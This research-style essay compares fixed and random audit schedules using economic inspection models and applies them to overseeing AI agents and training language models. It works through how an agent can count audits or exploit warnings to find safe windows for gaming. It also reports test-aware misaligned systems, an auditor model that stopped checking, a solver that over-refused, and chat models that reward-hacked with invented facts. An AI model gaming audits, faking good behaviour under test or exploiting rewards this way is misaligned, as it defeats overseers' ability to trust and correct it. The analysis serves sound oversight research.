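Fixed and random dates are easier to compare in a simple model than in practice. In this model, a task lasts twelve weeks and the overseer can carry out about three audits. Each audit examines one week's work, always catches gaming in that week, and reveals nothing about the other weeks. The agent gains 1 from each week of gaming and loses 5 whenever an audit catches it, so gaming pays off in any week when the chance of an audit is below 20%.

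If the overseer publishes the dates, the chance of an audit is 100% in three weeks and zero in the other nine. The agent behaves well in the three audited weeks and games the reward in the rest. It gains 9, and all three audits find honest work.

Now suppose the overseer tosses two coins each week and audits if both land heads. There are still three audits on average, but every week has a 25% chance of one. The average loss from gaming is then 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, which is more than the gain of 1, so gaming is never worthwhile.

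### Why the number of audits should vary

An overseer with a fixed budget might prefer to draw exactly three of the twelve weeks before the task begins. Seen from the start, each week again has a 25% chance. But the agent notices the audits as they happen and can count them. If the draw picks weeks 3, 4 and 9, the chances develop like this:

| Week | Audits left | Weeks left | Chance of an audit | Does gaming pay? |
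|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 25% | No |
| 2 | 3 | 11 | 27% | No |
| 3 (audit) | 3 | 10 | 30% | No |
| 4 (audit) | 2 | 9 | 22% | No |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 13% | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 14% | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 17% | Yes |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 20% | Breaks even |
| 9 (audit) | 1 | 4 | 25% | No |
| 10–12 | 0 | 3 to 1 | 0% | Yes |

The agent games in six weeks, none of which is audited. Over all 220 possible draws, an agent that counts the audits games in 3.6 weeks on average and ends up 2.6 ahead. Most of that gain comes after the third audit, when an average of 2.25 weeks remain and the agent knows that no audits are left.

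The weakness is the fixed total number of audits, because the agent can count those that have happened and work out how many remain. Drawing the dates in advance does no harm by itself. If the overseer made a separate random draw for each of the twelve weeks before the start and kept the results secret, every week would still have a 25% chance of an audit, whatever had happened before. Even a fixed total would be harmless if the agent learned of the audits only after the task was over, because it could not count them during the task.

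With separate draws, the workload is uncertain. About 3% of tasks would have no audit at all, and about 5% would have six or more. An overseer with 100 tasks running at once can avoid most of this uncertainty by drawing exactly 25 of them afresh each week. Each task then has a 25% chance of an audit every week regardless of its history, and the auditors always have 25 visits to make.

A weekly draw is also too coarse if an audit shows only what the agent is doing that day, since after a Tuesday audit the agent could game safely for the rest of the week. The overseer could instead give each working day a 5% chance of an audit. That again averages three audits over sixty working days, and the agent would gain 0.2 and lose 0.25 from a day of gaming.

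As the intervals get shorter, this approaches a constant hazard rate, meaning a constant chance of an audit per unit of time. If the rate is γ audits per week, the probability of no audit in the next t weeks is e^(−γt), however long ago the last one was. At a rate of 0.25, the average wait for the next audit is four weeks, whether the last audit was yesterday or ten weeks ago.

### When there are too few audits to go round

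As with the officials in Jharkhand, a moderate chance of an audit may not be enough to deter the agent. Suppose the agent loses 3.5 instead of 5 when caught, so that deterrence takes an audit chance of at least 29%. With a 25% chance each week, the agent then games in all twelve weeks, whereas publishing the dates of three audits would keep it honest in those three weeks. The overseer can do much better by announcing two audit-free weeks and setting a 30% chance of an audit in each of the other ten. This still takes three audits on average and deters gaming in all ten of those weeks.

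Lazear (2006) studied audits of this kind, which reveal only what the agent is doing at the time. Ball and Knoepfle (2023) explain in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* that, in Lazear's model, keeping an agent honest over a chosen set of times takes the fewest audits if they are spread evenly and at random over those times. With fewer audits available, the set has to be smaller. If the overseer can run only one audit and the penalty for being caught is 1.5, the agent behaves only when the chance of an audit is at least 67%, so the audit can protect only one week and its date might as well be public. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) report in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* that Lazear therefore concluded monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise.

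A teacher faces the same choice when she has twelve topics to teach but time to test only three. Keeping the three topics secret works if students lose a lot by failing a question. Otherwise, naming them in advance at least gets students to learn those three.

### Audits that reveal earlier gaming

So far, gaming has left no trace after the week in which it happened. Suppose instead that each audit reveals any gaming since the previous one, as an engineer's sample reveals that a road is short of gravel. The penalty for failing an audit is still 5, however many weeks of gaming it uncovers. If audits are announced for the end of weeks 4, 8 and 12, an agent that games for four weeks gains 4 and then loses 5, so audits on published dates now deter gaming completely.

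Random inspection dates work as well as published ones, but no better. An agent that has gamed once will fail the next audit, so it may as well keep gaming until then. With a 25% chance of an audit each week, it gains 4 on average for every 5 it loses, the same as with published dates.

Economic models of inspection disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether evidence lasts. Varas and colleagues study a case in which the effects of effort fade. A firm's quality is either high or low and can change at any time. Effort makes improvement more likely and decline less likely. Inspections reveal the current quality to the public. The firm faces no fines, but it profits from a good reputation.

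Effort made long before an inspection is worth less to the firm, because quality may have changed again by then and the benefit lies further off. Suppose that each year between effort and inspection halves its value, and that the firm makes an effort only if at least half the value remains. On a fixed schedule, the firm has least reason to work just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The inspections can therefore be at most a year apart. With random inspections at a rate of γ per year, effort keeps on average a share

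γ / (γ + ln 2)

of its value. This is one half when γ is ln 2, or 0.69 inspections a year. The regulator then needs 31% fewer inspections, because a fixed schedule has to be tight enough for the worst moment and is stricter than necessary the rest of the time.

### Inspecting to learn

Regulators also inspect to get information they can act on. An aviation authority that finds a dangerous fault can ground the aircraft, whatever the airline's motives. Varas and colleagues prove that fixed dates are best when this information is the main concern, and that random dates with a constant hazard rate are best when the main concern is incentives.

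The case for fixed dates is that inspection results take time to go out of date. Suppose that hard-working firms have high quality 80% of the time in the long run, and that half of any difference from this average disappears each year. A firm that has just passed an inspection still has a 99% chance of high quality a month later, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from another visit. The chance falls to 90% after a year and 82.5% after three years. Random visits would sometimes come a month after the last one and sometimes after many years.

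A regulator that cares about both purposes should combine the two methods. After each inspection, the firm is exempt from inspection for a fixed period, whose length may depend on the result. When the period ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the rest in a pool, from which it draws at random regardless of how long each firm has waited. By then, a longer wait adds little uncertainty, so the regulator has little reason to depart from the cheapest way of providing incentives.

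Varas and colleagues give examples of both random and fixed inspection dates. Restaurant hygiene inspections are usually random, since a restaurant could clean up just for an announced visit. Aircraft get a routine check every 400 to 600 flight hours. Teachers use surprise quizzes for material that students could cram at short notice, and scheduled exams for material that takes sustained study.

Their result on information, however, applies only to policies under which the firm always works hard, and to qualities that persist after the day of the inspection. Neither condition held when air-monitoring dates were published, so the readings were misleading.

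### Preventing breakdowns and seeking breakthroughs

Ball and Knoepfle assume that evidence of shirking lasts. In their model, an agent works or shirks on a project that can end in a breakthrough or a breakdown. Working makes a breakthrough more likely and a breakdown less likely. The overseer wants the agent to work throughout and looks for the cheapest inspections that achieve this. In the simplest version, an inspection reveals whether the agent has ever shirked. The overseer can punish the agent only by ending the project, and the agent then loses all future income from it.

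If neither breakthroughs nor breakdowns can happen, fixed and random dates are equally good, as in the example of the lasting evidence. Otherwise, the better choice depends on whether the agent's work affects breakthroughs or breakdowns more.

Suppose a guard works at a plant where nothing goes wrong as long as the guard is careful. If the guard is careless, there is a 50% chance each year of an accident that ends the job. The overseer can inspect in exactly two years, or toss a coin to decide between one year and three. Both plans require one inspection if the guard is careful. The threat of dismissal matters to a careless guard only if the job still exists when the inspector arrives. The chance of this is 25% after two years. With the coin toss, it is the average of 50% and 12.5%, or about 31%, so the random date is a stronger threat.

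Suppose an entrepreneur has a 50% chance of a breakthrough in each year of honest work, and none while diverting the investor's money. A dishonest entrepreneur's project will still be running when the inspector arrives, so the threat of dismissal is the same under both plans. With an honest entrepreneur, the investor pays for the inspection only if there has been no breakthrough by then, which has a probability of 25% if the date is fixed and 31% if it depends on the coin. The fixed date therefore gives the same deterrence for less money on average.

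Ball and Knoepfle describe this as a difference in attitude to risk over the date of punishment. The careless guard's chance of still having a job falls steeply at first and then levels off. Bringing an inspection forward by a year therefore adds more to the threat than delaying it by a year removes, so an uncertain date leaves the guard worse off. The guard is averse to this risk because carelessness makes the job likely to end soon, not because of temperament.

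By this reasoning, a coin toss between an inspection next week and one ten years from now would threaten the guard even more, but once next week passed without a visit, the guard would know that none was coming for ten years. As with the three pre-drawn audits, the agent learns from the absence of visits. A constant hazard rate gives the overseer the benefit of uncertain dates without creating a period that the agent knows is safe.

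### How many inspections the right timing saves

The best schedules of each kind follow from two short calculations. Let U₁ be the value of the project to an agent who works, and U₀ its value to one who shirks and never meets an inspector. Let b be the rate at which the project ends while the agent shirks, including any unrelated causes. With inspections every τ years, an agent who shirks keeps the income only until the first inspection, which is worth U₀ × (1 − e^(−bτ)). Shirking doesn't pay if this is no more than U₁, so the longest safe interval satisfies

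e^(−bτ) = (U₀ − U₁) / U₀.

With random inspections at a rate γ, the shirker's project ends at the rate b + γ instead of b, so its value falls to U₀ × b / (b + γ). The lowest safe rate is

γ = b × (U₀ − U₁) / U₁.

Suppose the guard's job ends for unrelated reasons at a rate of one per year, and carelessness adds accidents at the same rate, so b is 2. The job is worth 1.25 to a careful guard and 2 to a careless one. The entrepreneur's project also ends for unrelated reasons at a rate of one per year, but work adds breakthroughs at the same rate, so b is 1. The project is worth 1 with honest work and 2 without it.

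| | Best fixed interval | Inspections per project | Best random interval, on average | Inspections per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 5.9 months | 1.58 | 10 months | 1.20 |
| Entrepreneur | 8.3 months | 0.33 | 12 months | 0.50 |

With random dates, the guard's overseer needs about a quarter fewer inspections than with fixed dates, while the entrepreneur's investor needs 50% more. Ball and Knoepfle prove that with other numbers, the loss from choosing the wrong kind of schedule can be arbitrarily large. Random dates become more favourable when the agent is more impatient than the overseer, because impatience affects the threat in the same way as a higher risk of breakdown.

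### When inspections miss things

In the fuller version of the model, shirking leaves evidence only at a rate δ, so an agent who has shirked for a time t passes an inspection with probability e^(−δt). If δ is 5 per year, an inspection has a 34% chance of exposing a month of shirking and a 92% chance of exposing six months. Inspecting twice in quick succession is therefore wasteful, which counts against a constant hazard rate, since it sometimes puts inspections close together.

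Fixed dates remain best for work aimed at breakthroughs. They also become best for maintenance, unless shirking raises the risk of a breakdown enough. If it does, the best policy resembles the one Varas and colleagues found, even though this overseer cares only about incentives. Each inspection is followed by a break and then a random wait. For the guard in the table, with δ at 5, the break lasts 4.3 months. There is then a 68% chance that the overseer inspects at once. Otherwise, the overseer inspects at a constant random rate, after a further 5.4 months on average.

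This policy takes 1.69 inspections per project, and the best fixed schedule takes 1.72. Randomising therefore saves less than 2%, compared with 24% when inspections were perfect. For an overseer with mediocre audits, a random schedule may not be worth the administrative trouble, at least when evidence lasts and the agent can be dismissed for anything the audit finds.

Ball and Knoepfle find that random dates are better again when evidence disappears quickly enough after the agent goes back to work. If the date were known, the agent could greatly improve its chance of passing by behaving well just before the inspection, which they compare to cramming for an exam.

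Before choosing a schedule, an overseer needs to know how long evidence of gaming lasts. If a language model alters a file and a complete record of its actions survives, a review on a fixed date can reveal the change weeks later. Without that record, the overseer has to watch the work as it happens, and the twelve-week example with its nine free weeks applies.

### Agents that can weaken an audit

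An agent may also be able to put effort into making audits less effective. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) studies a company whose supplier may at some point discover a problem, such as a breach of safety rules. Only the supplier knows when this happens. It can report the problem, repair it quietly or pay to conceal it. The company can audit, penalise the supplier for an unreported problem, and offer to pay part of the repair if the supplier reports it.

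Suppose the repair costs 10 and concealment costs 4. If reporting the problem costs the supplier more than 4, concealment is cheaper. The company must therefore pay at least 6 of the repair cost, and a heavier penalty for silence would only strengthen the supplier's motive to hide the problem. Like false positives and limited wealth, this limits Becker's argument for enormous fines.

The best policy runs in cycles. At the start of each cycle, a supplier that reports a problem pays only a small share of the repair cost, and this share rises over time. A supplier that discovers a problem then has a reason to report it immediately, because it would pay a larger share later. If the supplier discounts the future by 10% a year, for instance, a share that grows by 10% a year removes any gain from delay, and the company needs no audits while the share is rising.

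The share cannot rise past the cost of concealment, so once it reaches that level the company has to rely on audits instead. It audits after a random wait with a constant hazard rate, because with a known date the supplier could put off spending until just before the auditor came. If the audit finds nothing, the share drops back to its lowest level and a new cycle begins.

Wang and colleagues find that fixed audit dates are best in one situation, where concealment is expensive and unreliable and the supplier can't afford the repair alone. The company then audits as soon as the supplier's share reaches the most it can pay. In their numerical results, the best audit frequency first rises and then falls as concealment becomes less effective. An overseer who learns that agents have become better at concealment may therefore need to audit more often or less often.

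The model depends on the company's ability to reward disclosure. The paper's example is the clothing company Levi's, which ends its contract with a supplier that hides a failure to meet its standards but works on a solution with one that reports the failure. The company in the model also has to commit to its offer. If suppliers expected it to withdraw the subsidy once they had confessed, they would have no reason to come forward.

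### What the agent must not know

All of these random schedules require that the agent not learn the result of the draw until it has acted. More exactly, the chance of an audit, given everything the agent knows when it acts, has to be high enough to deter gaming. In the twelve-week example, this means at least 20% in every week. The average over all weeks can be misleading, because the published dates also average 25% but tell the agent which weeks have no audit.

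Even a partial leak can therefore stop a random schedule from deterring gaming. Suppose the overseer audits each week with a 25% chance, and the agent is warned of half the audits. Out of 100 weeks, on average, 12.5 have an audit with a warning, 12.5 have an audit without one, and 75 have no audit. The chance of an audit in a week without a warning is 12.5 / 87.5, or 14%, and the agent gains by gaming in all of those weeks. To deter gaming again, the overseer would have to raise the audit rate to a third, or four audits in twelve weeks. The original schedule deters gaming only if the agent is warned of at most a quarter of the audits.

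An inspector can publish the rule for drawing inspection dates and still keep the dates secret. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, distinguish three arrangements in a simulation of regulators who audit companies' reports on their AI systems. With a public schedule, the company knows the dates. With a public rule and a private draw, the company knows how the regulator chooses the dates but not the dates themselves. With a secret rule, it knows neither.

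One of Burnat and Davidson's schedules picks four of twelve reporting rounds with a random number generator, but the company knows the generator's starting value and can use it to calculate all four dates. They rightly count this schedule as public, even though it looks random to outsiders. Their main simulations all use public schedules, so the results show what happens when secrecy fails but don't measure how much a private draw would help.

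A public rule with a private draw has an advantage over a secret rule because deterrence depends on what the agent believes. An agent that has never heard of the 25% chance might guess 10% and start gaming, and announcing the rate corrects that guess without extra audits. The overseer can also publish the draws after the task ends so that others can check whether it followed the rule. A secret rule may still suit an overseer whose true audit rate is too low to deter anyone, but it relies on agents overestimating the rate, and those that work on many tasks will eventually learn it.

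The same condition applies to tests of AI systems before deployment, where there may be no punishment except a refusal to deploy. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model a developer who doesn't know whether a system shares its aims. A misaligned system that can tell a test from the real task will behave well in the test and do as it likes afterwards, which makes the test worthless. They therefore assume that the developer can make the two look identical and prevent the system from remembering earlier tests, for example by running fresh copies.

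Suppose that a misaligned system gains 1 if it is deployed and does what it wants, loses 1 if it is deployed and does what the developer wants, and otherwise gets nothing. The developer deploys it only if it behaves well in all N tests. The system can't distinguish the occasions, so it has to behave well with the same probability g on each of them, and its expected gain is

g^N × (1 − 2g).

The system does best by behaving well with probability g = N / (2N + 2), where N is the number of tests. With one test, it behaves well 25% of the time and so has a 25% chance of deployment. With five tests, g rises to 42%, but the chance of passing all five is only 1.3%. A system that shares the developer's aims always passes. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests can screen out misaligned systems almost perfectly, even if the system has some imprecise information about whether it is being tested.

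If the system does remember its tests, the developer can keep it uncertain about which task is real by randomizing the number of tests. This works only if the developer commits to the number drawn. Sometimes that will mean deploying a system that may be misaligned without testing it first, when the developer would rather run another test. If the system expects the developer to run that test anyway, it can again tell which task is real, and the tests become useless.

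## A language model and its auditor trained together

A random audit schedule deters gaming only if the auditor keeps to it, and an auditor has little reason to keep checking once every audit finds good work. Agarwal and colleagues studied this problem by training two copies of a small language model together, a solver and an auditor. The solver writes programs for coding problems or declines to answer. The auditor reads each program and decides whether to challenge it. Each learns from its own rewards, and the solver's reward for gaming and the auditor's reward for auditing both depend on what the other does.

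### Why no fixed pair of choices is stable

Economists call this kind of conflict an inspection game. In a simple version with made-up numbers, the solver gets 1 for an answer, or −1 if the auditor checks it and finds it bad. Gaming also gives the solver an extra 0.5, which represents whatever makes gaming attractive. The auditor gets 1 for catching a bad answer, loses 0.1 for every check, and loses another 0.5 if the answer it checks is good.

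| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Solver does good work | Solver 1, auditor −0.6 | Solver 1, auditor 0 |
| Solver games | Solver −0.5, auditor 0.9 | Solver 1.5, auditor 0 |

In every cell of the table, either the solver or the auditor would gain by switching strategy. If the auditor always checks, the solver gets a higher payoff from good work than from gaming. But once all the work is good, each check lowers the auditor's payoff by 0.6, so the auditor does better to stop checking. Without checks, the solver does better by gaming, and the auditor then does better by checking again.

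The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) compares this to a penalty kick in football, where a predictable goalkeeper or kicker would lose.

With an audit rate of p, gaming earns the solver 1.5 − 2p on average. This equals the 1 from good work when p is 25%. In general,

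p = gain from gaming / (reward − penalty),

where the penalty is a negative number, here −1. This is the break-even point of the deterrence condition when audits catch everything. If a share q of the answers is good, checking earns the auditor 0.9 × (1 − q) − 0.6 × q on average, and not checking earns nothing. The two are equal when q is 60%, or in general

q = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + loss for checking good work).

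### Larger penalties, less checking

The solver's rewards don't appear in the formula for q. If the trainer changes the penalty from −1 to −4, the equilibrium audit rate falls from 25% to 10%, but the share of good work stays at 60%. Undetected gaming therefore rises from 30% to 36% of all answers. If the trainer instead increases the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 4, the share of good work rises to 87% and the audit rate doesn't change.

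The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this penalty paradox in 1989. According to *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), he used it to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as a fixed part of the environment. A driver makes this mistake by considering only how likely the police are to catch speeders, and not that the police adjust their patrols to how many people speed.

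Rauhut and Junker tested the paradox on 196 people in a laboratory. Half of them could steal 5 points from another participant, and the other half could spend 5 points to inspect someone and receive 10 for catching a thief. A caught thief lost 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. At equilibrium, the larger penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%.

In fact, theft and inspections both fell. Among people who started with the small penalty, the theft rate typically fell from between 54% and 66% to between 33% and 46% after the penalty increased. Inspections fell from around 50% to between 31% and 40%, a much smaller drop than predicted. Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern in a simulation by making about half of each decision random. They conclude that punishment deters people because people are not perfectly strategic. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment,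 Less Control?*, also found that people learn only slowly in such games.

Models in training also change gradually, and they may not settle at the equilibrium. In the example, auditing increases while more than 40% of answers are gamed. Once the audit rate passes 25%, gaming declines. When gaming drops below 40%, auditing declines too, and when the audit rate falls below 25%, gaming increases again. Ishikawa and Fontanari found such cycles in a model of large populations in which citizens and inspectors copy more successful peers.

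In smaller populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the behaviours, which cannot return because nobody is left to copy it from. Crime was more likely to disappear when penalties were either high or barely larger than the gain from crime than when they were in between. A language model may get stuck in a similar way, because training can only reinforce what the model still tries. Getting stuck is useful if gaming has disappeared, but harmful if auditing has.

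### Committing to an audit rate

The paradox disappears if the inspector can commit to an audit rate in advance, a possibility that Maschler (1966) explored in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. In the example, a binding announcement that 26% of answers will be audited makes gaming worth 0.98, compared with 1 for good work. Gaming then falls from 40% to zero with almost the same number of audits as at equilibrium. A larger penalty now reduces the auditing needed, and with a penalty of −4 an audit rate of 11% is enough.

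*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves a similar result for an inspector with a limited number of visits. If the inspector commits to the equilibrium probabilities, the inspected party obeys the rules while any visits remain. *Audit Games* (2013) applies the idea to hospitals that check whether employees looked at patient records without good reason. A hospital that commits to a published audit policy does better than it would in any equilibrium without commitment.

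But whoever commits to an audit rate has to care about preventing gaming, not just catching it. An auditor with the rewards in the table would lose about 0.16 per answer by committing to 26%, because it would only ever check good work. If it committed to 24% instead, the solver would always game, and the auditor would earn about 0.22 per answer from catches. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) likewise found that when the inspector commits first, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations. The trainer, who is harmed by bad work, should therefore set the audit rate.

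The paradox also weakens if the auditor's reward grows with the penalty, as it would for an auditor on commission, like Medicare's recovery contractors. Suppose the auditor's reward for a catch is always half the gap between the solver's reward and penalty. Changing the penalty from −1 to −4 then increases the auditor's reward from 1 to 2.5, and the share of good work rises from 60% to 80%.

### Adjusting the rewards during training

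Agarwal and colleagues did not fix an audit rate in their experiment. Ideally, the solver would do good work with hardly any auditing, but this is not an equilibrium, so they kept changing both models' rewards to hold the models near it. They first assigned a value to each outcome from the overseer's point of view:

| Outcome | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1 |
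| Wrong program, caught by the auditor | 0.5 |
| Solver declines to answer | 0.1 |
| Correct program, wrongly challenged | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, not caught | −1 |

An outer procedure picks the models' rewards from eight ready-made profiles instead of using these values as the rewards. Some profiles reward the solver more for declining or the auditor more for catches. In each of 80 rounds, the procedure picks a profile, trains the solver for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75, and measures the overseer's average value on problems kept out of training. It chooses profiles by Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each profile around its average result so far and picks the profile with the highest score. Profiles with few recent trials get more widely scattered scores, so the procedure keeps testing them.

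Both models started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming. To challenge a program, the auditor writes a one-line test that a correct program should pass and the faulty one should fail. The benchmark's own tests determine whether the program is really correct. Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives that used the same total number of training steps:

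| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Default profile throughout | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The paper counts every wrong program as a hallucination, whether it was a guess or an honest mistake. By this measure, the changing rewards reduced hallucinations by 52% relative to the best alternative. On 400 recent programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, the hallucination rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for the fixed rewards of 0 or 1, a reduction of 32%.

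Most of the improvement seems to come from the solver declining problems it could not solve. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the final solver to answer every problem, 58% of its programs were wrong, not much below the 62% before training. On the problems it would normally have declined, 86% were wrong. So it had learned to recognise many of its likely failures, which is useful when a wrong program does more harm than no program.

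The overall result was worse on LiveCodeBench, where the solver completed fewer problems than the one trained on fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and the overseer's average value was lower than with the untrained model. The overseer's table gives a refusal a lower value than a wrong program that the auditor catches, so declining a hopeless problem lowers the average value if the auditor would catch the wrong program more than 73% of the time.

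### How fixed rewards failed

Partway through training with the default profile, the auditor left 99.7% of programs unchallenged. The profile gave it 1 point for a catch, but took away 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. It lost nothing by staying silent, even if the program was wrong.

This also removed the solver's reason to decline. A correct program earned the solver 1, while an uncaught wrong one earned 0.1, the same as declining, so guessing was always worthwhile. If the auditor had caught half of the wrong programs, and each of those had scored −1, guessing would have been better than declining only on problems where the solver had at least a 38% chance of success.

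Agarwal and colleagues attribute the auditor's silence to the growing number of correct programs, as the inspection game would predict. But about 60% of the solver's output on the held-out problems was still wrong at the end, so a shortage of errors is unlikely to explain all of the silence. The large penalty for invalid tests may have mattered as much.

Training the solver alone failed in the opposite way when declining earned 0.1 and a wrong program earned nothing. The solver declined 97.5% of the held-out problems and all 400 from LiveCodeBench. Declining this often probably didn't maximize its reward, since an attempt had a higher expected reward than a refusal whenever its chance of success exceeded 10%. But when every program in a group of rollouts failed, any refusal had a positive advantage. Training may have reinforced these refusals until the solver declined easier problems too.

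The experiment leaves open why changing the rewards worked. The procedure used each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were almost equal. None of the alternatives switched between profiles at random, so the benefit may have come from variety rather than good choices. Agarwal and colleagues also ran each method only once. They had reliable tests for every program, which overseers of most other work lack.

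### Hidden review of unflagged answers

For work without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol that they have not yet tried. The auditor flags answers that look wrong, and a more expensive judge, such as a human expert, reviews all the flagged answers and a random share of the rest. The draw takes place after the solver has answered and the auditor has decided, and neither model sees the result. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose reward. The engineers who re-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings in Gujarat played a similar role to the judge.

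Suppose the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers in the earlier example, and the auditor loses 10 for each bad answer the review shows it missed. The auditor then loses 0.5 on average for each bad answer it ignores, and the equilibrium share of good work rises from 60% to 70%. Even if the auditor never flags anything, the solver faces a 5% chance of review. With a perfect judge, this deters gaming if the gap between reward and penalty is at least 20 times the gain from gaming. The penalty paradox does not weaken this protection, because the trainer sets the review rate and a larger penalty does not reduce it.

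The trainer can also use the judge's reviews to estimate how many errors the auditor misses, as long as it weights the reviews correctly. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge finds 80 of them wrong. The judge also reviews 45 of the 900 unflagged answers and finds 9 wrong. Each of those 9 stands for 20 unflagged answers, so the auditor missed an estimated 180 errors. Adding the 80 it caught gives 260 wrong answers, or 26%. Averaging the 145 reviewed answers without weights would give 61%. The trainer shouldn't record unreviewed answers as correct, since nobody has judged them.

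### Planting errors for the auditor to find

An older remedy is to plant known errors so that the auditor always has a chance of being rewarded for checking. In the example, checking is worthwhile for the auditor only if at least 40% of answers are bad. If the reward for each catch were 100 instead of 1, this threshold would fall to 0.6%. The trainer could then plant six errors in every 1,000 answers, and the auditor would have reason to keep checking even if the solver never gamed its rewards.

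*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2019) describes a system of this kind called TrueBit. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain without a central authority. They are supposed to check one another's work, but checking takes time and rarely finds anything. Paying people to check doesn't ensure they do it properly, and paying them for the errors they find works only if they expect to find some. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found in simulations that the problem gets worse when invalid transactions are rarer.

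In TrueBit, whoever does a computation prepares both a correct and an incorrect answer. About once in a thousand tasks, a random draw requires them to submit the incorrect one, and anyone who reports it wins a jackpot. If checking a task costs $1, the jackpot must be at least $1,000 for checkers to break even. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay an extra 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation to fund the system.

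A large jackpot could also tempt someone to submit a wrong answer on purpose and report it under another name, so TrueBit requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot. Participants must also be unable to tell, before they check, which errors are planted. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) points out that if only a few known operators plant errors, checkers might watch only those operators. It suggests hiding small rewards that a proper check would uncover, so that checkers are paid without anyone submitting a wrong answer.

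In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) object that a decentralised system has no trusted party to decide whether a checker was right, so planted errors require an extra mechanism, such as a committee vote. A laboratory training an auditor avoids this problem by breaking a correct program itself, so it knows what the auditor should find. Planted errors therefore take less work than hidden reviews, which need a judge for every answer. But they show only whether the auditor catches the kinds of error someone thought to plant, and an auditor trained on them might learn to recognise planted errors while missing the solver's own.

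## Random audits with fines while training a chat model

Agarwal and colleagues found that an auditor that learns from its own rewards may stop checking. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues avoided this by having the training program audit answers at random, at a rate the trainer sets. They trained small chat models on everyday requests, for which no set of tests can determine whether an answer is good.

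In economics, rent-seeking means gaining income by influencing a regulator instead of producing something more valuable. Wang and colleagues treat the chat model being trained as a firm and the model that scores its answers as the regulator. Rent is the part of an answer's score that its true quality doesn't justify.

### A cheap score, a better score and outside judges

The proxy reward comes from a small reward model, which is a language model trained to output a score. The gold reward is the average score from two larger reward models. Wang and colleagues trained the small model to give a higher score to whichever of two answers had the higher gold reward. On ordinary answers, the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.71.

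They express both rewards in standard deviations, written z_p for the proxy and z_g for gold, so the rent on an answer is

ρ = z_p − z_g.

A second measure, the capture index, is the share of the proxy gain that isn't real:

capture index = 1 − (rise in gold reward) / (rise in proxy reward).

If training raises the proxy reward by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the capture index is 40%.

Audits bring the gold reward into training, so the policy could also learn to exploit errors in the gold reward models. The main measure for the audit runs is therefore a win rate from outside judges. Two versions of Google's Gemma 4 compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with the same model's answers before reinforcement learning. They judged each pair in both orders because such judges tend to favour the first answer. A win rate of 0.5 would mean no improvement.

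### What the models learned without audits

Wang and colleagues first trained policies from two open model families, Qwen and Llama, using a proxy from each family for each policy. Across these four combinations, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was rent. The gold reward rose at first, then levelled off with hardly any decline. The answers improved, but by much less than the proxy reward indicated.

The policies gamed the two proxies in different ways. Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident specifics, and policies trained on it presented invented details as fact 97% to 100% of the time when asked about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The Llama proxy gave high scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained on it learned to avoid answering factual questions, which they did in 67% to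 98% of cases.

A better proxy would have left less to game. In a simpler test without reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues kept the answer with the highest proxy score out of 64 for each prompt. The capture index was 42% when the proxy had learned from 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. The Qwen proxy in the audit runs had learned from only 3,000, a number chosen to match the accuracy of the proxies from the other families. Those runs therefore show what audits can do when the proxy is weak. Wang and colleagues did not test whether using the same number of gold scores to train a better proxy would have helped more.

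### Clawback and fine in one formula

An answer that escapes an audit earns its proxy reward, z_p. An audited answer loses that reward and earns

z_g − F × max(0, ρ − τ).

The first term claws back the rent by replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward. The second term is the fine, which is F times the amount by which the rent exceeds a tolerance τ. If the rent is below τ, there is no fine.

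The tolerance matters because the proxy makes many errors that nobody has exploited. When two standardised scores have a correlation of 0.71, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.76. Many answers from an untrained model would therefore show some rent by chance, and fines for them would in effect be false positives.

If p is the audit rate, the average reward for an answer is

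z_p − p·ρ − p·F·max(0, ρ − τ).

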